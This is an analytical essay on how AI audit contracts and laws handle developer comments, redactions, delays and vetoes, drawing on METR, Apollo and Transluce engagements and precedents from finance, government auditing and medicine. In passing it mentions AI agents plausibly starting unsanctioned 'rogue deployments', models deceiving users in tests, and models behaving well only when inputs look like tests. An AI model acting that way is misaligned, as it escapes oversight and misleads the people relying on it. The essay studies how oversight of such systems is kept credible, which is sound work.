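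A wrong setup can also make a model look safer than it is, and the developer has much less reason to point that out. In a test of hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute, letting a model use 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) instead of 10 million improved its performance by up to 59%. An auditor who sets a low token limit might wrongly conclude that the model can't carry out an attack. OpenAI publicised this result and gives evaluators guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models, but developers with more to hide may be less helpful. The AAIMES Network wants evaluators to publish the model version and settings they tested, which would let outsiders catch some of the errors that neither side reports.

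### Older procedures

The EU gives companies and governments that receive credit ratings a narrow version of this right. A rating agency must notify the rated body during its working hours, at least a full working day before publication, and include the main grounds for the rating so that the body can point out factual errors. The minimum notice was 12 hours until a 2013 amendment. In 2016 the EU's markets authority fined Fitch €60,000 for not giving Slovenia the full 12 hours before a downgrade.

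One day is enough to spot a wrong debt figure, and a short window limits the time for leaks, which can be very profitable in financial markets. A day would rarely be enough to rerun an AI test.

On 5 August 2011, in a well-known case outside the EU rule, Standard & Poor's showed the US Treasury a draft announcement of its downgrade of American government debt. Within hours, Treasury officials found a $2 trillion error in the projections. The agency corrected the error but still announced the downgrade that evening. The Treasury accused it of replacing an economic rationale with a political one to save its conclusion. The agency replied that the error made little difference over the few years that mattered most for the rating. An auditor can legitimately keep a conclusion after losing some of the evidence for it, but its report then needs to explain why the remaining evidence is enough, so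 that readers don't have to rely on competing press statements.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. American government auditing standards require an audit report to include the audited body's response to the findings, conclusions and recommendations, along with any corrective action it plans (the "views of responsible officials"). GAO normally gives an agency between 7 and 30 days to comment. It can allow more than 30 only if its head decides the extra time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate. GAO usually prints the agency's letter in the report and answers the points it rejects. If the agency doesn't respond in time, GAO can publish without its views.

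Federal law also requires GAO to disclose any significant change it made to a finding, conclusion or recommendation because of an agency's comments, and to give its reasons. This requirement is close to the change log proposed above and would be the most useful part for AI auditors to copy. AI auditors would still lack GAO's security, because a developer can often replace an auditor whose report it dislikes, and an agency cannot replace GAO.

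British public inquiries show how a right to respond can become excessive. In Maxwellisation, an inquiry tells people it intends to criticise them and lets them respond before it publishes. The name comes from the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court after government inspectors concluded in 1971 that nobody could rely on him to run a public company properly. The Court of Appeal ruled against him in 1974, holding that the inspectors did not have to show him their tentative conclusions. Inquiries adopted the practice anyway, and the rules for inquiries under the Inquiries Act 2005 now require a warning letter before any significant criticism.

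Sir John Chilcot opened the Iraq Inquiry in 2009 and completed it in July 2016. Many people blamed the delay on Maxwellisation, which gives people a chance to respond to criticism of them before a report is published. In August 2015 Chilcot was still waiting for the last responses, and bereaved families threatened to sue unless he set a deadline. Maxwellisation was only partly to blame, because the inquiry had also spent years negotiating with the government over secret documents. It evidently improved the report, since Chilcot said that some responses had led him to relevant papers the inquiry had never received. But without a firm deadline, nobody could tell when the process would end. A similar delay would do more damage in AI, where a developer may replace a model within months, so the auditor's report could describe a product that nobody uses any more.

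The EU's Digital Services Act puts a platform's response to its audit in a separate document. The largest online platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has one month from receiving the audit report to adopt an audit implementation report, which sets out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify doing so and describe what else it has done about any breach the auditor found. It must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit.

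The platform writes its implementation report after the audit is finished, so it can't use the report to bargain over the audit's wording. But that is also too late to prevent a factual error, so the report can supplement a review of the draft but not replace it. Charnock and colleagues want AI developers to publish a similar follow-up, with a timetable, reasons for any refusals and regular progress updates. A month would be generous for a repair like Anthropic's, which took less than a day, but reasonable for a recommendation to hire and train more people to review alerts.

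## Redactions, delays and vetoes over publication

After pointing out factual errors, the developer may still control what the public reads. A veto lets it block a whole report or a single conclusion. A redaction removes specific information from the published version. A delay is usually meant to give the developer time to fix a flaw before publication.

Redactions, delays and vetoes all have honest uses. For example, if an auditor discovers a way to steal a model, the public report should not contain the instructions. A developer's control over publication becomes suppression when it leaves readers with a conclusion the auditor does not hold, or stops them from learning that evidence is missing. This definition depends on the effect, so a developer can suppress a finding without meaning to.

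Suppose an auditor finds that a monitor catches 95% of attacks by a released model but only 60% of attacks by a newer model that the developer uses internally. The developer removes the 60% figure because the newer model is secret. That reason may be genuine, but readers will now think the monitor works well, which the auditor doesn't believe. Adding one sentence would fix this: "We cannot publish some of our evidence, and it made us less confident in the monitor." If the contract forbids that sentence, the auditor should leave out the 95% figure too.

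### Four tests for a publication clause

Four questions show how much room a clause leaves for suppression:

1. What may the developer remove? "Instructions for an attack" is a narrow ground, while "non-public information" covers nearly everything an auditor learns inside a company.
2. Who decides whether a passage fits the description?
3. May the auditor tell readers that something is missing and how it affects the conclusions?
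4. Who sees the full version, apart from the auditor and the developer?

Vetoes can mislead readers even when every published sentence is accurate. Suppose ten audits produce three critical reports and the developers block two of them. Readers see eight reports, one of them critical, so about 13% of audits seem to find serious problems when the true figure is 30%. If the auditors may announce that two reports were blocked, readers know that between one and three of the ten were critical, and most will guess three.

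When readers guess that a gap in a report hides bad news, developers have a reason to block only what they must. That reason is weaker if developers routinely redact heavily, because a gap is then no sign of bad news.

Sometimes an auditor can't explain what is missing without revealing it. METR found some of the redactions Anthropic requested hard to describe clearly for this reason. In such cases, the auditor can limit itself to saying which way the missing evidence shifted its view, for example that it made the auditor more worried. This warns the reader while revealing very little to a competitor.

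### The terms in five AI engagements

METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after OpenAI had reviewed it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out in May 2026 and covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic followed in November, the same month OpenAI announced its pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce.

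| Engagement | What the developer may remove | Who decides | What the auditor may tell readers | Who sees the full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5 | In law, any conclusion that depends on non-public information | OpenAI | That OpenAI had to approve the report | METR and OpenAI |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | A company's own non-public information | Each company | That redactions matter, where METR thinks they do | METR, with a private report for each company |
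| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Anthropic | That Anthropic redacted evidence, and whether findings depend on it | METR and Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI makes the request | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | At least Apollo and OpenAI |
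| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | OpenAI makes the request, and Transluce can appeal | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

#### A veto that OpenAI promised not to use

OpenAI could have blocked METR's conclusion about the risk from GPT-5, because METR relied partly on OpenAI's confidential answers to a list of questions. The report covered three ways the model might cause a catastrophe, including by sabotaging AI development, but did not assess whether GPT-5 was aligned.

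METR worked under similar terms when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential material, not to approve METR's conclusions. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It was free to publish anything that depended only on public information.

According to METR, OpenAI suppressed nothing. But an informal understanding protects an auditor only while the people who made it still want to honour it, and they are most likely to change their minds over the first seriously damaging report. Outsiders also can't tell whether a developer with a veto has blocked other reports. METR drew a similar conclusion and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

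#### The right to leave silently

The Frontier Risk Report removed the companies' right to approve publication. They received a draft as notice a week before release, and METR made small edits for accuracy or to add information. METR published the unflattering judgment that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, though not ones that would be hard to shut down.

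However, a company could leave at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell anyone. In effect, the company could veto publication of everything METR had learned about it. Suppose five companies join such an exercise and one leaves after its private report turns out badly. The public report then covers only the four with better results, and readers who treat it as a picture of the industry will be too optimistic.

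METR offered this option partly to maintain its relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it pushed back on a redaction only when it had a fairly strong reason to. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the core assessment. Dropping a weak claim is usually good practice, but it is a concern if the auditor would have kept an equally weak flattering one.

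METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. This spares readers a long list of trivial cuts, but they must rely on METR's judgment of what is trivial, which METR acknowledges was subjective.

The terms a company agrees to could worsen from one report to the next. In May, OpenAI accepted the Frontier Risk Report without a right to approve it, but in June it required approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol report.

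#### Better terms and more redactions at Anthropic

Anthropic's terms improved within weeks. On 20 October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes that altered none of its conclusions.

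For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers about the redactions. Under these better terms, Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The difference probably reflects how much METR saw. The October review relied on a single document, Anthropic's internal risk report. For the later assessment, METR also saw internal benchmark scores and training metrics and interviewed staff. An auditor who sees more confidential material has more to leave out, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of suppression.

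The November redactions were not suppression under the definition above. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, announced the redactions at the top of the report, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But the redactions did prevent readers from checking its reasoning.

Outsiders could still check some of METR's evidence. The main public evidence was a combined benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Outsiders can argue for either explanation because the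 numbers are public.

METR was also uncertain about its overall estimate of a twofold speed-up and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. That range is almost as wide as the one from the public benchmark analysis. Although the two ranges measure different things, their similar widths suggest that the hidden evidence did not make METR's estimate much more certain. The hidden evidence may have mattered more for METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

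According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Redaction makes a claim to have found nothing especially hard to check, because readers need to know where the auditor looked.

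#### What an auditor can do with the private version

Readers can still benefit from someone else's access to secret evidence. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, where the company's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible.

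In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR would have had much less basis for disagreeing without the private report. From one of the private indicators, it calculated a speed-up of 1.97, which the public statement described as "less than two". That was literally true but could easily leave a reader thinking of 1.3 or 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

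An auditor with both versions can also judge whether the developer's own redactions are fair. When Anthropic wrote its first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, in 2025, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts and discussed the redactions in its review. But for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR saw non-public evidence and did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

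That same review shows that criticism of a developer can be published. METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since. Because METR harshly criticized Anthropic's reasoning and not its model, the review doesn't show what Anthropic would do with a report that called a model dangerous.

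#### Conversations that need the company's confirmation

Apollo's terms define the grounds for redaction most clearly of the five. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is hard to enforce because embarrassing facts about a company are often also confidential. If a secret training run went badly, OpenAI could honestly object to publication because the run was secret.

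Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

There is a decent case for the rule, because employees speculate, misremember and repeat rumours, and a report that quotes an engineer's guess about a system she doesn't work on may mislead readers. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. OpenAI may not want to attest to that, and Apollo can look for the gap in the monitor's logs only if OpenAI provides them. If OpenAI refuses to attest to the claim or provide the logs, Apollo can publish only that the company declined to confirm something relevant to the monitor.

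Even this could get the engineer into trouble if only three people knew about the gap. Apollo should group such refusals by topic and ask for attestations on several matters at once, so that a request doesn't point to one conversation.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a developer can allow more. METR reported individual researchers' remarks without naming them, including one who said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up. It also published the results of informal staff polls, which it treated as very loose evidence. Labelling such evidence as weak solves much of the problem of unreliable remarks without giving the employer control over them.

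Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". Its head of research used this right within three weeks to complain publicly about the pilot's narrow scope. Apollo had already acknowledged that the terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the agreed scope in writing, so developers and auditors should publish it at the start.

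#### Models the public may not read about

For its pilot, Transluce agreed not to publish results about internal-only models. This restriction is stricter than a redaction because it covers every such result, however little it reveals. If Transluce found that a released model deceived users in 2% of tests and an internal model did so in 15%, it could publish only the 2% figure.

OpenAI has obvious reasons for the bar, since competitors would like to know what its next model can do and a result may be out of date by the time the model is released. But internal models are often the most capable, and employees may already be using them to write code and run experiments. The Frontier Risk Report covered these models at four companies, including OpenAI, and discussed their risks in general terms.

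Because Transluce is allowed to say when restrictions affected its conclusions, it could presumably disclose in this example that it had tested an internal model and that its full findings were less reassuring than its published ones. OpenAI might object that this disclosure is itself a result about an internal model. The two sides should settle the wording before the tests begin. They should also agree that the bar on publishing such results ends when OpenAI releases the model, since Transluce might otherwise have to withhold findings about a product that millions of people use.

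Sending the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee is a safeguard even if the public never sees them. The committee has had the power since 2024 to delay a model's launch, so the findings could still lead it to stop a dangerous release.

But the committee also hears the final appeal over redactions, and it is poorly placed to decide what the public should read. Its members are responsible for OpenAI's safety, so criticism of OpenAI's safety tests is partly criticism of their own work. A better appeal body would be an outside arbitrator who has signed the same confidentiality agreement and must decide within, say, ten days.

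### How much secrecy is justified

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show outside evaluators far more than it would publish and let them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

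The best argument for this arrangement is that developers will show auditors more if they can keep some of it secret. Suppose a developer would show an auditor 100 documents if it could redact the report, but only 20 if the auditor could publish everything. If the developer then lets the auditor publish 40 of the 100, both the auditor and the public see more than they would have without redaction. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. METR thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with outsiders who will not pass them on.

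Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the November redactions on X. He acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. If faster AI progress is dangerous, keeping such details from competitors is good for safety as well as for Anthropic. The argument is self-interested but plausible, because an analysis of what slows research at a leading lab would help any rival decide where to spend money.

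Critics reply that readers who can't see the evidence have to take the conclusion on trust, which an audit was supposed to make unnecessary. Brinsa writes that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic controlled the evidence. METR itself noted that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Secrecy also hides honest mistakes, since outside statisticians can't tell whether METR misread an internal chart.

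How long a redaction should last depends on the kind of secret. Instructions for an attack should stay secret for as long as the attack works. Most trade secrets lose their value much faster. A training metric that would help a competitor in November 2026 may be of only historical interest by 2028. Redactions made for commercial reasons should therefore expire, perhaps after 18 months, unless the developer can explain why the secret still matters. Readers could then check old audits, which would give auditors more reason to be careful.

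A second auditor could also read the full version much sooner. Suppose two auditors read the same evidence to answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If they independently reach the same answer, the chance that both are wrong is 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 6%. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both would see only what the developer had supplied, and people in a small field tend to share assumptions. Still, the second auditor might need only two weeks, and it could publish just whether it agreed, without revealing any secrets.

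A legislature could also demand the evidence. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks members should want to see METR's full report. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them.

Auditors could also publish how many favourable and unfavourable items there were and how many of each the developer redacted. Suppose the evidence behind a report consists of 20 items that favour the developer and 20 that don't. If the developer redacts 8 of each, commercial secrecy is a plausible explanation. If it redacts 2 favourable items and 14 unfavourable ones, readers have good reason to be suspicious, although the unfavourable items may happen to be more sensitive.

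### Time to fix a flaw

A developer may ask an auditor to delay publishing a flaw until the developer has repaired it. OpenAI includes "responsible disclosure periods" in its protocols for embedded assessors. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the manufacturer first, because publishing it immediately would help attackers before users could protect themselves.

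Security researchers have learned to set a deadline for publishing the flaws they find. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details even if they haven't. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is 7 days. The CERT Coordination Center, which has handled such reports since 1988, normally waits 45 days.

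A delay with no end date can become a veto. The developer decides how fast to work on the repair, and it has less reason to hurry while secrecy protects it from embarrassment. Some flaws may also have no known repair. If an auditor finds that a model behaves well only when its inputs look like a test, the developer may need years of research to change that, or may never manage it, so an auditor who promised to wait for a fix might never publish.

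A 90-day delay is probably too long for most AI audits, since the developer may have replaced the model by then. Thirty days would give the developer time to repair a filter or a monitor. The wait should end early if the developer finishes the repair. It should also end if the developer releases the model or advertises the audit, because people then start to rely on the system. If the wait ends before the repair is finished, the auditor can publish the finding without the details that would help an attacker.

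Many findings don't need a delay. Nobody could have attacked Anthropic with the news that it had miscounted a survey answer. Even for a dangerous flaw, the auditor can announce at once that it has reported a serious problem with the monitor and will publish the details by a named date. This notice lets customers be careful in the meantime. Only the auditor should be able to extend the date, and it should publicly explain why.

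Even a delay of a few weeks matters if an important decision is made during it. If a government chooses a model on 1 March and the critical report comes out on 10 March, the delay has almost the same effect as a veto. The auditor should therefore be free to share the finding in confidence with anyone who has to make a serious decision about the model before publication.

### The levothyroxine study

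The best-known example of what a publication veto can do comes from medicine. In the late 1980s, Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare Synthroid with three cheaper versions of the same thyroid drug, levothyroxine. Synthroid's manufacturer paid for the study and presumably expected its product to perform best. The contract barred Dong from publishing anything without the manufacturer's written consent.

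Dong finished the study in 1990 and concluded that all four products were interchangeable for most patients. Boots, which by then owned Synthroid, spent the next four years attacking her methods and alleging misconduct. The university investigated and found only minor, easily corrected problems. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* accepted her paper after its own review and was about to print it in January 1995. Boots then reminded her of the contract. Lawyers for the university told her it would not defend her if Boots sued, and she withdrew the paper.

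Later that year, people at the company published their own analysis of her data, which reached the opposite conclusion. The *Wall Street Journal* made the dispute public in April 1996. Knoll, which had bought Boots's drug business, eventually relented, and the journal published the study in April 1997, seven years after Dong had finished it. She and her colleagues estimated that switching to the cheaper products could save American patients $356 million a year. Even at half that figure, the delay would have cost patients far more than the roughly $250,000 spent on the study.

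The contract failed all four tests. It named no grounds for refusing consent, left the decision to the company, gave Dong no right to announce a refusal, and made no provision for anyone else to see the results. It also set no deadline for settling disputes, so the company could keep contesting the paper's accuracy for years without admitting that it disliked the conclusion.

Dong's results contained no real secret, since other researchers could have bought the same pills and repeated the study. Boots therefore had a much weaker claim to confidentiality than a developer whose auditor has read its training data. But no outsider can repeat an audit of an internal model, so a suppressed audit could not be replaced by another team's work, as Dong's study in principle could have been.

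Many American universities now refuse to sign contracts that let a sponsor veto publication. They typically give the sponsor a fixed period, often 30 to 90 days, to comment on a manuscript and file for patents, after which the researchers can publish. An AI auditor could ask for the same clause, with a narrow exception for dangerous or truly secret details.

### Publication rights in drug trials

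The Dong case became famous because it was extreme, so it can't show how common such clauses are. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda et al., 2016) provides some figures, based on the protocols (study plans) of 647 randomised trials with industry involvement that six research ethics committees approved between 2000 and 2003.

Of these plans, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of them (86%), the company had the right to review or reject manuscripts. Only 39 agreements (9%) put no limits on publication. The other 24 referred to separate documents that the researchers couldn't get.

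Kasenda and colleagues then compared the plans with the journal articles. They found articles for 268 of the trials whose agreements they could read, and 197 of those articles (74%) did not mention the agreement. In 25 cases, statements in the article suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but 18 of the 25 plans contained restrictions.

The study doesn't show how often companies used these rights, and the 86% counts both the right to review a manuscript and the much stronger right to reject it. The trials are more than 20 years old, and practice may have changed. But the comparison between plans and articles is relevant to AI because it shows that readers can't rely on authors to disclose the terms. In 18 of those 25 cases, a reader who believed the authors' statement would have been wrong.

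METR and Transluce do better than most of these authors because both publish the main restrictions they work under, but they paraphrase their contracts. Quoting the relevant clauses would reveal no trade secrets and would let readers see where a legal right differs from an informal understanding, as it did in METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Two audits of hiring tools

Two audits from around 2020 show how much it matters who tells the public about the result. Both concerned companies that help employers screen job applicants.

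Pymetrics, which assessed job applicants through simple computer games, hired a team from Northeastern University led by Christo Wilson. The team inspected the company's source code and data to check whether the code enforced the "four-fifths rule", an American guideline that every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. It did, and the team published its methods and results in a peer-reviewed conference paper in 2021.

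Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. They knew the system best, but an auditor who shares a byline with the client has to agree with it on every sentence, which gives the client more influence than a right to comment would. The audit also covered a narrow question. A tool can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still fail to predict who will do the job well, or be unfair to disabled applicants. The paper did at least make its questions clear, so critics could see what it had left out.

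HireVue, which sells automated assessments of video interviews, commissioned an audit from ORCAA. In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The audit covered only one use, hiring people early in their careers, and did not test the facial analysis that critics had attacked HireVue for using. HireVue announced at the same time that it had stopped using that feature. Readers had to accept restrictions on how they used the report to get access to it. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, objected that the audit did not support HireVue's broad public claims.

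HireVue could leave the report unaltered, publicise a favourable summary and make the full text hard to discuss, so most people saw only the summary. This can be suppression under the definition above, because a reader of the announcement may believe the auditor cleared all of HireVue's products.

An audit contract should therefore cover the developer's own publicity. It could let the developer quote the report only if the developer links to the whole public version and places no conditions on readers. The auditor should also have the right to correct misleading claims about its findings publicly, without asking first. Otherwise, under a strict confidentiality clause, the auditor may be the only organisation that can't point out an error in an advertisement, even though it knows best why the advertisement is wrong.

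### Who receives the full report under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act lets the largest online platforms remove information from the public versions of their yearly audit reports if publication might disclose confidential information, create significant weaknesses in the security of the service, undermine public security or harm users. The platform must then send the complete report to the European Commission and to the national regulator where it is established, with its reasons for each removal.

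The platform first decides what to redact, as the developer does in most AI engagements, and "confidential information" is as broad a ground as any used there. But the full version goes to officials who don't work for the company and can act on what they read. They can also compare it with the published version and see whether the platform removed mainly bad news.

The public gains less from the rule, because the statement of reasons goes to the regulators and ordinary readers may see only a black bar. A developer that copied the rule for AI could also publish its reasons, at least in general terms such as "training method" or "security weakness". It could also send the full report to a government institute before a law requires it. Such institutes already test unreleased models, and a developer that trusts them with its model would find it hard to argue that the audit report is too secret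 to share.

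## Laws and standards that bind AI auditors, and who enforces them

Most of the terms so far come from private contracts and voluntary policies. If a developer breaks a promise not to suppress unfavorable findings, the auditor can sue or complain. Usually nobody else can enforce the contract, and the public may never hear about the breach. A few laws go further, but nearly all of them put the duties and penalties on the company that needs the audit, not the auditor.

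### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act applies to online intermediaries of all sizes, but it requires yearly audits only for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits cover recommendation algorithms and other sources of risk on the service. A developer doesn't need an audit just because it has built an AI model.

Article 37(3) bars the auditor from taking a fee that depends on the audit's result. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months after it. After ten consecutive years with the same auditor, the platform must find a new one.

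A ten-year limit does little to reduce an auditor's incentive to please the platform in the hope of renewal. With the invented figures used earlier for rotation, an auditor writing the first of ten reports gains about $260,000 by pleasing the platform, compared with $300,000 with no limit. The ban on other services is also narrow, because a firm can audit a platform's handling of disinformation and sell it tax advice in the same year.

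The Act requires the auditing organisation to be free of conflicts of interest and to include a declaration of interests in its report. It has no recusal procedure for individuals. The platform may not hamper or unduly influence the audit, and it has no express right to correct a draft.

The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act. It has no similar power over the auditor, and there is no official list of auditors from which it could remove one. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not the independence of an audit.

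### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has stricter rules for auditors, but few AI audits fall under them. They apply to notified bodies, organisations that a national authority designates to check certain high-risk systems before sale. A notified body must be independent of the developer, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the developer's competitors. Bak-Coleman found the last condition missing from AEF-1. Notified bodies also may not do consultancy that conflicts with their independence.

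The EU AI Act's article on notified bodies does not expressly ban pay that depends on results. The EU's 2008 template for product-safety laws does, and it also bans paying assessors by the number of assessments. A notified body that took a success fee would probably still breach its general duty of impartiality. Developers can appeal against a decision, but the Act gives them no right to comment on a draft.

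This is the only law covered here that lets a regulator fine the auditor. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. A notified body with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €60,000. Losing its designation would hurt it far more, because it could no longer do the work.

Under the EU AI Act, most developers of high-risk systems, including makers of hiring tools, may assess their own systems. The main exception is biometric systems whose developers have not fully applied the EU's official technical standards. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for most of the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, so there is no enforcement record yet.

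A separate part of the Act covers frontier models, as does the code of practice for general-purpose AI that the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find an evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

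The code has no detailed rules on fees or recusal but is stronger on publication. Developers send the Commission's AI Office any available reports by the outside evaluators, on terms that let the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. These terms are subject to existing confidentiality agreements, so a strict contract can still keep a report from the public. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show another way to meet the Act's requirements. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act.

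The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to do so. The experts must be independent of every AI provider, not just the one being evaluated, and those on the Commission's scientific panel must also publish declarations of interest. Since the Commission chooses the experts, a developer can't choose a lenient one. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure against it, but this right to respond doesn't include editing the experts' findings.

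### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best evidence of what happens when a law requires AI audits. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use certain automated tools to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

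Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. The rules contain nothing about contingent fees, individual recusal or draft reports. Auditors face no penalty under the law, but an employer that breaks it faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

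In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so only about 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit has no such tool or is ignoring the law.

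The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

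Most applicants cannot know that a missing audit affected them, so a system that relies on complaints will miss nearly all violations. The comparison of the 32 companies is more worrying, because the department reviewed those companies and still missed most of the potential violations.

Neither study tested whether the audits were honest. Lara Groves and colleagues came closer in *Auditing Work* (2024), interviewing 16 people who worked with the law. They found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and reported that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. They concluded that the law had left auditors, vendors and employers to decide among themselves what it meant, at the expense of job applicants.

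*AB 1405* (2025), a legislative analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, attributes the growth of AI auditing firms largely to New York City's Local Law 144 and names Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and BABL AI. The city's supervision of auditors and their clients developed much more slowly than the market.

### State laws on frontier developers

California and New York passed the first American state laws on frontier AI safety in 2025. Both require developers to publish information about their safety practices, but neither requires an outside audit. Illinois does require one, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The rest of the law closely follows those of the other two states, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

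The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, they must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. A developer whose models all fall below the computing threshold is exempt, however capable the models are.

Under the Illinois Act, a developer may pay its auditor but may not make any payment, or its size, depend on the audit's results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, so a developer can't hire an auditor it has invested in. The Act does not define "financial interest", which could cover only shares and loans or could also include consulting contracts. The broader reading could stop Anthropic from using Accenture as its auditor.

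The auditor must list everyone who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and its procedures for managing those conflicts, but it does not have to recuse anyone. A tester who is discussing a job with the developer could therefore stay on the team as long as the report mentions the discussions.

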